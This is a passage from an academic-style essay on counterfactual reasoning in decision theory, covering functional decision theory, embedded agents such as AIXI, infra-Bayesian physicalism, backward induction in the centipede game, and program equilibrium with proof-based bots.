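    for k in range(1, n + 1):
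        s = s + k
    return s

def quick_total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

Both programs compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and both return 55 when *n* is 10. The upper one makes ten additions, and the lower one uses a formula. Suppose `total(10)` had returned 56. If we are supposing something about the function both programs compute, then `quick_total(10)` would have returned 56 too. But if we are supposing something only about the upper program, perhaps that its loop ran differently, we have no reason to expect a different answer from the formula.

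A general theory needs a criterion for when two programs perform the same computation that is looser than having identical text but stricter than computing the same function. If their text must be identical, an agent's choice has no bearing on a copy whose variables have different names. If computing the same function is enough, a program that takes no input and returns 1 performs the same computation as anything else that returns 1, including a count of the Earth's moons. Running the same algorithm might be a suitable criterion, but there is no agreed definition of when two programs do that.

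Near-copies are harder still, and a predictor's model of an agent is usually a near-copy at best. Suppose two programs agree on 99 of 100 possible inputs. They compute different functions, but if they give the same output on the present input for the same reason, it seems wrong to treat them as unrelated. If the present input is the one input where they differ, it would be a mistake to expect the same choice from both.

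*On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz's critical review, shows how strange the consequences of supposing that an algorithm gives a different output can be. We understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But if we suppose that FDT gives a different output, we change what every follower of FDT does in that situation, anywhere in history.

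Schwarz imagines somebody deciding whether to have children. She knows that children would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. Her father may have faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose the probability that he did is one half, and that a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 80, and never existing 0. CDT treats her existence as fixed, so it recommends having no children, which is worth 100 rather than 80. FDT also takes into account what her father would have done. If FDT recommended having no children, there would be an even chance that she never existed, so having no children is worth only 50, compared with 80 for having them. FDT therefore recommends having children, which makes her miserable.

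One commenter replied that this story leads to a regress, because the father must have reasoned about his own father in the same way. If everyone in the family followed FDT and each generation's choice was certain to match the next one's, it would be hard to explain how the family began. Schwarz answered that he had in mind a case with uncertainty, in which nothing impossible happens.

A better reply may be that the father's choice was a different output from the daughter's. FDT's formula takes the agent's beliefs and its model of the world as inputs, and a father and daughter will rarely share all of these. But another question from Schwarz makes this reply harder to defend. Suppose FDT recommends different things in two problems. When we imagine it changing its advice in one, may we keep its advice in the other fixed?

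Functional decision theory (FDT) needs a rule for how similar two inputs must be before an algorithm's outputs on them vary together, and its formula doesn't supply one. If we always keep the output on other inputs fixed, the daughter can ignore her father, but nobody has a reason to cooperate with a near-copy whose beliefs differ in some trivial detail. If we don't, FDT may recommend an act because some other act would be useful in a different problem.

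Even exact copies are hard to count. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, describes a program running on two servers in different rooms. This looks like two copies, and there still seem to be two if we move the servers next to each other. But if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against random errors, are there still two copies? And if we make an ordinary computer's wires thicker, does it run more copies of the program?

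Kosoy concludes that there is no such thing as the number of copies that have made the same observations. A universe either runs the program on those observations or it doesn't, though we may be uncertain which. This is enough for Newcomb's problem, where it doesn't matter how often the predictor runs the agent. But it requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program.

### Agents that are part of their environment

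We can avoid all these questions by placing the agent outside the world. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Each environment takes the agent's actions as inputs, so a counterfactual about a different action is an input counterfactual. This makes the separability claim true by construction for AIXI.

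Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, because they are made of something different from what they reason about. A real agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kinds of parts, and has no clearly defined input or output channels.

The mathematics also fails when an environment contains agents like the one we are modelling. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is more complex than any environment it considers. If its environment contains another AIXI, the true environment isn't among those it considers. Two copies of AIXI in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore couldn't consider the correct hypothesis about each other.

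Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove that AIXI has the failures commonly attributed to it. They concentrate on a variant that predicts its own actions and observations together, as a single history, so it no longer treats its actions as coming from outside the world. But if it evaluates an action by what it would then expect to observe, it again conditions on its own actions, and it may have learned that some of them almost never occur.

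*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but is part of the environment and computed by it. Its actions are events in the world, so we can't find their consequences just by feeding them in from outside. Everitt and colleagues therefore extend CDT and EDT to this setting, and find one natural way to extend CDT and two ways to extend EDT. There are two for EDT because an agent that treats its choices as evidence could consider either its next act or everything it plans to do. Putting the agent inside the world doesn't tell us what varies with its choice, and CDT and EDT still disagree about that.

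### Finding oneself in the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel give the most developed formal answer in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They start from a problem for dualistic agents. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, not the pixels of a camera, so a dualistic agent must also learn "bridge rules" that translate between the two. These rules are complicated, and they give the agent's own viewpoint an importance it doesn't have in physics.

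Suppose somebody throws a towel over an agent's camera. If the agent is dualistic, the hypothesis "the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black" is only slightly more complex for it than "the laws of physics stay the same", because "all black" is a simple observation. A physicist would dismiss the first hypothesis, because a covered camera is an insignificant and complicated event in the universe as a whole.

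Kosoy and Appel's agents instead use hypotheses that describe the world from no particular viewpoint. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computations. The computational part covers every way of assigning outputs to programs, including mathematically impossible ones, because the agent hasn't worked out what all the programs return. The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty, which means it has a set of probability distributions with no opinion about which is right, and it judges each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy.

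This lets us define what it means for a universe to run a program. In Kosoy's informal version, we compare how the physical world would look if the program returned 0 with how it would look if the program returned 1. If the two worlds are completely different, the universe runs the program. If they look the same, we have no reason to think it does. If they partly overlap, the amount of overlap determines the probability that the universe runs it.

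The bridge transform turns this into mathematics. To each combination of outputs and a physical state, it adds a set of outputs that the physical state leaves open. This set must include what the programs actually return, and the hypothesis must allow the physical state to occur with everything in the set. Suppose there is only one program, and a hypothesis allows two kinds of physical state:

| Physical state | Outputs it can occur with | Sets the transform allows if the program returns 0 |
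|---|---|---|
| The screen shows 0 | 0 | {0} |
| The screen is blank | 0 or 1 | {0} or {0, 1} |

When the screen shows 0, the physical state allows only one output, so the universe must be running the program. When the screen is blank, the state may allow both outputs, in which case nothing in the world depends on what the program returns. The definition is more complicated with probabilities and many programs, but the idea is the same.

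An agent can use this to find itself. Its source code is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares what the world would be like if its program raised the left hand on seeing a red room with what it would be like if the program raised the right. If the two worlds differ under the hypothesis, then the universe runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room without needing a separate bridge rule.

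The counterfactuals are also simple. We suppose that a program returns 1 by keeping only the distributions that give every other output probability 0. In Newcomb's problem, suppose a hypothesis allows a full box only if the agent's program takes one box. When we keep the distributions where it takes one box, the box is full, so the agent compares the payoff from taking one box when the box is full with the payoff from taking both when it is empty. We don't have to mark where the program is called or draw an arrow from the algorithm to the prediction.

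When `other()` is a rewritten copy of `agent()`, the computational part still includes cases where `agent()` cooperates and `other()` defects, because it allows any assignment of outputs. The two outputs vary together only if the agent's hypothesis rules these cases out, perhaps because the agent has proved that the programs are equivalent. This gives a reasonable answer to the question about near-copies, since a hypothesis can represent a partial connection between two programs as well as a complete one. But the answer depends on what the agent believes about the programs.

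### Which memories is the agent responsible for?

One could evaluate a policy by supposing that the agent's program follows it on every possible input. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive definition. It makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that somebody has started with fake memories. An agent that must account for such copies can't fully trust its own memory, so it can't learn reliably.

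Kosoy and Appel therefore prefer a "fair" definition, which is unrelated to fair problems. The agent's program has to follow the policy only on histories it could really have reached. The universe must have run the program at every earlier step, and the program must have chosen the actions in the remembered history. If someone starts a copy partway through a made-up history, the agent treats the copy's actions as external events. The definition still works for an agent that sleeps and wakes, because its sequence of actions and observations continues where it stopped. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative because they have only one result supporting it.

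This is a new answer to the question of what to keep fixed. Two runs of the same program on the same input can differ in status because of their histories, so sharing an algorithm isn't enough to make them vary together. It is less clear whether this draws the line in the right place, since a predictor in Newcomb's problem might simulate an agent from a made-up past, and the agent may have good reason to care what that simulation does.

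The theory also puts an odd restriction on what agents can want. When the screen was blank, the transform allowed the set {0} as well as {0, 1}, so the agent couldn't rule out that the universe was running the program out of sight. Kosoy and Appel's agents can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Because they judge policies by the worst case, a wish for some program not to run could never affect their choices. Their preferences therefore have to satisfy a "monotonicity principle", under which running more programs is never worse.

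Such an agent ranks the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome, however much suffering the universe contains. Kosoy calls the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework, and she doesn't know how to reconcile it with human preferences. It may be possible to keep the theory's account of counterfactuals and replace its account of preferences, but both come from the bridge transform.

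### Does the theory concede that we need the code?

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge assuming that the agent has access to its own source code. A program can easily meet this assumption, because there are standard techniques for writing programs that refer to their own text. But the code also appears in the formula for the value of a policy, since "the agent follows this policy" means that this particular program returns these particular actions.

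This clearly departs from the separability claim. However, the code has a different role here than in Slepnev's construction, where the agent's search determined what each rejected option was worth. Kosoy and Appel use the code to find the parts of the world that depend on the agent's choice, not to determine what each option is worth. They treat the agent's code and its policy as independent variables, so they can ask what would happen under each policy, including those the code doesn't implement.

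We can grade an agent without repeating its own conclusions by comparing the policy its code actually implements with policies drawn at random from some baseline. The rarer it is for a random policy to do at least as well, the more intelligent the agent. This comes close to the standard Soares and Fallenstein wanted, in which the agent is part of the problem description.

But counterpossibles are still a problem under the theory. Kosoy says that counterfactuals are meaningful only if there is Knightian uncertainty about what the agent will do. If we already know that its program returns 1, no distribution in our set gives any probability to 2, so nothing is left when we keep only the distributions where it returns 2. An observer who has run the program therefore has to set the result aside before asking what the program could have achieved, as Leong recommends.

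Infra-Bayesian physicalism is itself a theory of counterfactuals, but it requires us to identify the agent by its program. If an agent were mistaken about its own code, it would search the world for the wrong program and conclude that it controls whatever that program controls.

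## Can we say what another agent would have done without its code?

An outside observer usually doesn't have the agent's source code. We see a person, an animal or a trained neural network do something, and we want to know what it would have done in other circumstances. This is an input counterfactual. If we had the agent's program, we could run it on the other input, but otherwise we need another method.

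Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, work through an example with trained agents in a small simulated world. Two identical rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill, and one of two gates opens at random. An unknown agent goes through the left gate and takes the red pill, which ends the run. The researchers ask whether the agent would have taken the red pill if the right gate had opened.

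If we could reset the simulation, we could open the other gate and see what the agent does. Déletang and colleagues suppose that they can't, so they train two agents of their own, one to collect red pills and one to collect green, and record what each does. They then assume that the unknown agent is equally likely to be either type, and that its type is independent of which gate opens. After seeing it take the red pill, they put the probability that it is a red-lover at 0.996. A red-lover takes the red pill about 99.6% of the time, so the probability that this agent would have taken red in the other room is about 0.996 × 0.996, or 0.992.

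The answer depends on the list of types. Suppose we add agents that take red in the left room and green in the right, and consider all three types equally likely. The new type fits the observation as well as the red-lover does, so each now has a probability of about one half. The 0.992 falls to about 0.5 even though we have learned nothing new about the agent. Déletang and colleagues accept this and say that we can't hope to make meaningful counterfactual claims without a suitable reference class of agents.

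We need neither the code nor the reference class if we can test the agent ourselves. In another experiment, a pill lies at one end of a T-shaped maze. One agent trained only in mazes where the type of floor indicated the pill's position, and another trained with every combination of floor and position. In mazes where the floor indicates the position, both agents find a pill on the left 99.6% of the time. When the experimenters place the pill without regard to the floor, the agent with the varied training does as well as before, but the other finds it only 54% of the time, because it learned to choose a direction based on the floor.

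Testing is less helpful if we want to know what varies with an agent's choice. Déletang and colleagues also put a red and a blue agent in a corridor, where both step left or right at the same time. One leads and the other copies it, apart from an occasional random step. Watching them doesn't reveal which one leads. But if somebody pushes red to the left and blue steps right, the probability that blue leads rises from 0.5 to 0.823. If the agents are instead two copies of one deterministic program, pushing one has no effect on the other, so the test finds no dependence between them, although their choices always match. A push changes the act but not the program, so someone who cooperates with a copy will say that it tests the wrong counterfactual.

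### A move that a rational player never makes

Game theorists regularly need to know what players would do after a move that nobody makes. Suppose that two players take turns to stop a game or go on, with these payoffs:

| Where the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at the first move | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at the second move | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at the third move | 3 | 1 |
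| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

This is a short version of the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in the early 1980s. The standard method, backward induction, starts from the end. At the third move, player 1 would stop, because he would get 3 by stopping and 2 by going on. Player 2 would therefore get 1 by going on at the second move, so she would stop and take 2. That would leave player 1 with nothing, so he stops at the first move and gets 1. Both players would have done better if neither had stopped.

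Player 1 stops because of what he thinks player 2 would do if he went on. But according to the argument, a rational player never goes on, so she would have to decide what to conclude from his move. Let *q* be the probability she then gives to his going on again at the third move. Stopping gives her 2, and going on is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, so she should go on if *q* is more than one third. If player 1 thinks the probability that she would go on is more than one third, then, contrary to the argument, he should go on and stop at the third move to collect 3.

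### Aumann's defence

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, play follows backward induction. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The theorem assumes that players would choose rationally at every move, including moves they know the game won't reach. Critics objected that if player 1 continued the game, rationality would no longer be common knowledge, so we couldn't use it to predict what player 2 would do next.

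Aumann considers this objection unsound, but he also found a way around it for centipede games. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, assumes only that players choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. A player is rational in this sense if, when he chooses, he doesn't know of another choice that would give him more. In our game, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose play reaches the third move. Player 1 is rational, so he stops there. Player 2 knew that he would, so when she went on she knew that she was giving up 2 for 1. She wasn't rational, so play never reaches the third move.
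2. Suppose play reaches the second move. Player 1 knew that it would go no further, so when he went on he knew that he was giving up 1 for nothing. He wasn't rational either.
3. Player 1 therefore stops at the first move.

Backward induction is a way to work out what would happen after a move, whereas this proof establishes what must have happened before it. The proof still uses counterfactuals, since it compares player 2's payoff with what she would have got by stopping. But these are easy to evaluate, because the rules fix what each player gets when somebody stops.

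The proof depends on judging player 2 by what she knows when her turn comes. Aumann shows this with an example that has three possible states of the world:

| State | Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Go on, then stop at the third move | Go on | Player 1 stops at the third move |
| β | Stop, but go on at any third move | Go on | Player 1 stops at once |
| γ | Stop, but go on at any third move | Stop | Player 1 stops at once |

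At the start, player 2 can't tell α from β, and player 1 can't tell β from γ. In α, player 2 goes on and gets 1, although stopping would have given her 2. If we judge her by what she knew at the start, she did nothing wrong, because in β player 1 would go on at the third move and she would get 4. But in β the game never reaches her, so once her turn comes, she knows the state is α and should stop. Under the more lenient test, everyone in the example counts as rational in every state, and backward induction fails.

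Aumann's 1998 result covers centipede games and doesn't extend to every game in which players take turns and see all earlier moves. *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno, 2016) offers a more general treatment without counterfactuals. In its models, a state specifies only the actual course of play, with no plans for positions that the game doesn't reach.

### What player 2 makes of a surprise

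Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, grants that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises, but argues that the theorem can't tell us whether staying on the predicted path is rational. We judge whether stopping was rational by asking what would have happened if the player had continued, and Aumann insists that his theorem has no implications for what players would do off that path.

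Binmore prefers a different equilibrium, which also exists in our game. Player 1 stops at once, and player 2 plans to go on with probability one third if she gets a turn. Player 1 would then expect 3 × 1/3 = 1 from going on, the same as he gets by stopping. Player 2's plan doesn't affect her payoff, because her turn never comes. Neither can gain by changing plans, but going on would be just as rational for player 1. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality shouldn't make us reject this equilibrium.

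The philosopher Robert Stalnaker locates the missing information in the players' minds. A player who deliberates, according to Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, has to consider what the other players might believe about the effects of his choices, as well as the effects themselves. In *Belief revision in games* (Stalnaker, 1998), he adds that whether a choice is rational depends on the players' policies for revising their beliefs after a surprise. If player 2 was certain that player 1 would stop, her probabilities don't determine what she should think when he goes on, because she would have to divide by zero. She needs an explanation of his move, and several are available:

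| Her explanation | Chance he goes on again | Value to her of going on | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| His hand slipped | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| He hopes she will go on, and will stop next time | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| He chooses by tossing a coin | 1/2 | 2.5 | Go on |
| He always goes on | 1 | 4 | Go on |

All four are compatible with what she believed before he moved, so backward induction needs an assumption about which kind of explanation she would choose. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) states such an assumption for games in general. Each player believes that if he switched strategies, everyone else would still be rational and would hold the same belief about their own opponents. The condition sensibly leaves out the player himself, since imagining a switch to a worse strategy means imagining that he isn't rational. In our game, player 1 would have to believe that player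 2 would still trust his judgment after he had gone on, which Binmore doubts.

Balkenborg and Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, prove that a weaker condition is enough. Each player has to know that the players will be rational at later moves, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Player 2 can then regard the first move as a blunder and still expect player 1 to stop at the third. But they treat each move as though a separate person made it. If a single program makes both of player 1's moves, the fault that produced the blunder may still be there at the third move.

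### How far does Binmore go?

Binmore wants a model of the player that covers irrational as well as rational behaviour, because a player who deviates is behaving irrationally and the others would be foolish to ignore it. The second part of his earlier paper, *Modeling Rational Players* (1988), explored what it takes to model rational players as computing machines. *Rationality and backward induction* (1997), the published version of his reply to the formal literature, maintains that how we should interpret the counterfactuals depends on the context, which the formal models leave out.

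This is the closest precedent in game theory for rejecting the separability claim, but it does not imply that we need the code. Player 2 has to know how people who continue at the first move tend to behave at the third. Déletang and colleagues get this kind of knowledge from their reference agents, and Player 2 does not need to distinguish between two programs with the same tendencies.

If we do have player 2's program, we can find out what it would do by running it on the input "player 1 went on". So player 1's payoff from going on is well defined, given her program and his plan for the third move. It is harder to say what her program should assume. If she knows that player 1's program stops at the first move, she has to ask which other program could have produced the move she sees. Taylor's policy-dependent source code raises the same question and does not answer it.

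### When a deviation is a change of program

Player 2 has to guess what kind of player would have gone on. In a program game, she could read the other player's code. Oesterheld, who studies such games, explains the idea to Filan in the February 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two players each choose whether to keep $1 or give the other $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both keep, each gets $1. Keeping pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the program version, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and then makes the choice.

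A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one while the other's program stays the same. Economists and computer scientists have invented this setting several times since the 1980s, and the early papers all found the same solution:

```python
def clique(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == MY_SOURCE:
        return "give"
    return "keep"
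```

If both players submit `clique`, both give and each gets $3. If one submits anything else, the other keeps its dollar, so the deviator gets at most $1. We can check this by running `clique` on the deviator's code and seeing what it returns. We don't need a theory of impossible outputs, because changing player 1's program is an input counterfactual about the opponent.

But this assigns a value to programs rather than acts, because a game against `clique` is an unfair problem. A copy of `clique` that gives earns $3, while any other program that gives earns nothing.

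The solution is also fragile. An extra space in one program, or a rewording such as "if the programs differ, keep, otherwise give", is enough to make both players keep their dollars. Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament, many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

One might require programs to respond only to how their opponents behave, not to how they are written. The difficulty, Filan points out, is that `clique` and its reworded version really do behave differently, because each gives only to exact copies of itself. We could compare them only on opponents that are already impartial, but then we need another way to define which programs are impartial. Filan suggests that a recursive definition starting from one simple program might do this. Oesterheld replies that his work already contains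 a recursive definition of programs that rely on simulation, which partly addresses the problem. He also says that robustness (not depending on spaces and semicolons) is still an intuitive idea that game theorists haven't made into a formal solution concept.

Much of Oesterheld's work is about programs that simulate each other. A program could run its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would run each other forever. We can prevent this by having the program give with probability 0.1, and otherwise simulate the opponent playing against it and copy its move. Each level of simulation then has a one in ten chance of being the last. The innermost program gives and each program above it copies that move, so both players give. Against this program, a player who always keeps gets $1 plus a 10% chance of $3, or $1.30 on average, which is less than the $3 each player gets when both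 give.

Any program that gives to this opponent gets $3, whatever the program's code. We can therefore state the value of giving to this opponent without mentioning that code.

### Dividing ten dollars

In the game where two players split $10 by each writing down a whole number, a good predictor writes 1 when it predicts its opponent will write 9. Slepnev first used the game in the comments under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. In that version, both players were programs that could read each other's source code. A commenter wanted an algorithm that finds the best symmetric outcome when it plays against itself and gets as much as possible from an opponent whose demand never changes.

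Such an algorithm demands 5 when it plays against itself. It demands 1 against a program that always demands 9, because a higher demand would leave both with nothing. Slepnev pointed out that it is not a program equilibrium for both players to use this algorithm. Either player could raise their income from $5 to $9 by replacing it with "return 9".

| Program | Against itself | Against "return 9" | What "return 9" gets |
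|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's algorithm | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| "Return 5" | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The stubborn program in the lower row forms an equilibrium with itself, because nobody gains by demanding more from it. But it loses a dollar whenever it faces a 9 that nobody chose with it in mind.

The commenter wasn't convinced that taking 1 is a mistake, and compared the fixed program to a rock with "take 9" written on it. If somebody left the rock there because they had worked out how the agent would respond, then the agent's algorithm influences whether the rock is there, and the agent shouldn't conclude that taking 1 is best. If nobody had considered the agent, the rock would be there whatever the agent did, and refusing would only cost it a dollar. The commenter couldn't turn this into a formal argument.

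The opponent's code is `return 9` in both cases, so the agent can't tell them apart by reading it. The agent would have to know how the opponent came to run that code, so the world program has to include the person who wrote that code. Program equilibrium settles the matter by stipulating that the opponent's program stays fixed if a player submits a different one.

This doesn't settle how to divide the money. "Return 9" and "return 1" are also in equilibrium with each other, as is any other pair of fixed demands that add up to 10. Slepnev saw this as the real obstacle. If a program could maximize its utility in every game and still cooperate with itself, we could define the fair outcome of any game by letting the program play against itself. He thought it very unlikely that such a program exists.

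### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Being able to work out what the other player will do can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. In a version known since at least 2011 as "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor:

```python
def world():
    big_box = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 2:
        return big_box + 1000
    return big_box
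```

The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about its code. The agent can run `predictor()` in full. Whatever it returns, the agent can then prove that taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor can infer this from the agent's code, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. The one-line program `return 1` gets the million, because any predictor can tell that it will take one box.

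A proof-searching agent that knows the prediction is 2 can't also prove that the predictor is right about it. If it could, it could prove that it takes both boxes. As in the original construction, it could then prove that taking one box pays five billion, and would take one box, so one of the two statements would be false. Once the agent has worked out the prediction, it can no longer prove that the prediction varies with its choice. An agent that stopped thinking earlier might have found a short proof that its output matches the predictor's, and taken one box.

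One remedy is to decide how to respond to the simulation before running it. An agent that will take one box whatever the simulation shows is as easy to predict as `return 1`, and gets the million. This resembles UDT, which chooses a whole policy in advance, but a UDT policy specifies what to do after each observation. Here the agent deduces the prediction from code it had from the start, rather than observing it. The agent would therefore need a policy for its own reasoning, including when to stop.

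### Putting the counterfactual into the program

One could also try to write programs that check how the opponent would respond to their own choice. FairBot, a standard proof-based program, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes a version whose condition seems to involve a hypothetical. It cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, then you cooperate".

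The post's author finds this closer to how people think about such games. To show that two of these programs cooperate, we assume that one defects and look for a contradiction among possible worlds, where each further world represents one player's picture of the other. The contradiction appears two worlds deep, compared with four for FairBot, so the reasoning goes no further than "I imagine you imagining me". The author also warns that the "if" is a material conditional, which doesn't express real dependence, so it is trivially true when the opponent always cooperates.

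In fact, the new program does exactly what FairBot does:

1. If the system proves that the opponent cooperates, it can also prove the conditional, so the new program cooperates.
2. If the new program cooperates, it has found a proof of the conditional. The system can verify that proof, so it can prove that the program provably cooperates. Together with the conditional, this proves that the opponent cooperates.

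The author acknowledged this in the title of a July 2026 follow-up, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. The clause about the program's own cooperation did not change what the program did.

In the comments on the earlier post, the author suggests giving the agent a complete report on its options. The agent would cooperate only if the report showed that the opponent would match its move, whether it cooperated or defected, so it would defect against a program that always cooperates. But if the report comes from a proof search, we can't prove what the agent will do unless we assume that the proof system is consistent, since an inconsistent system would support any report. A related design that the author tried needed this assumption twice, once about the real match and once within the agent's model of its opponent.
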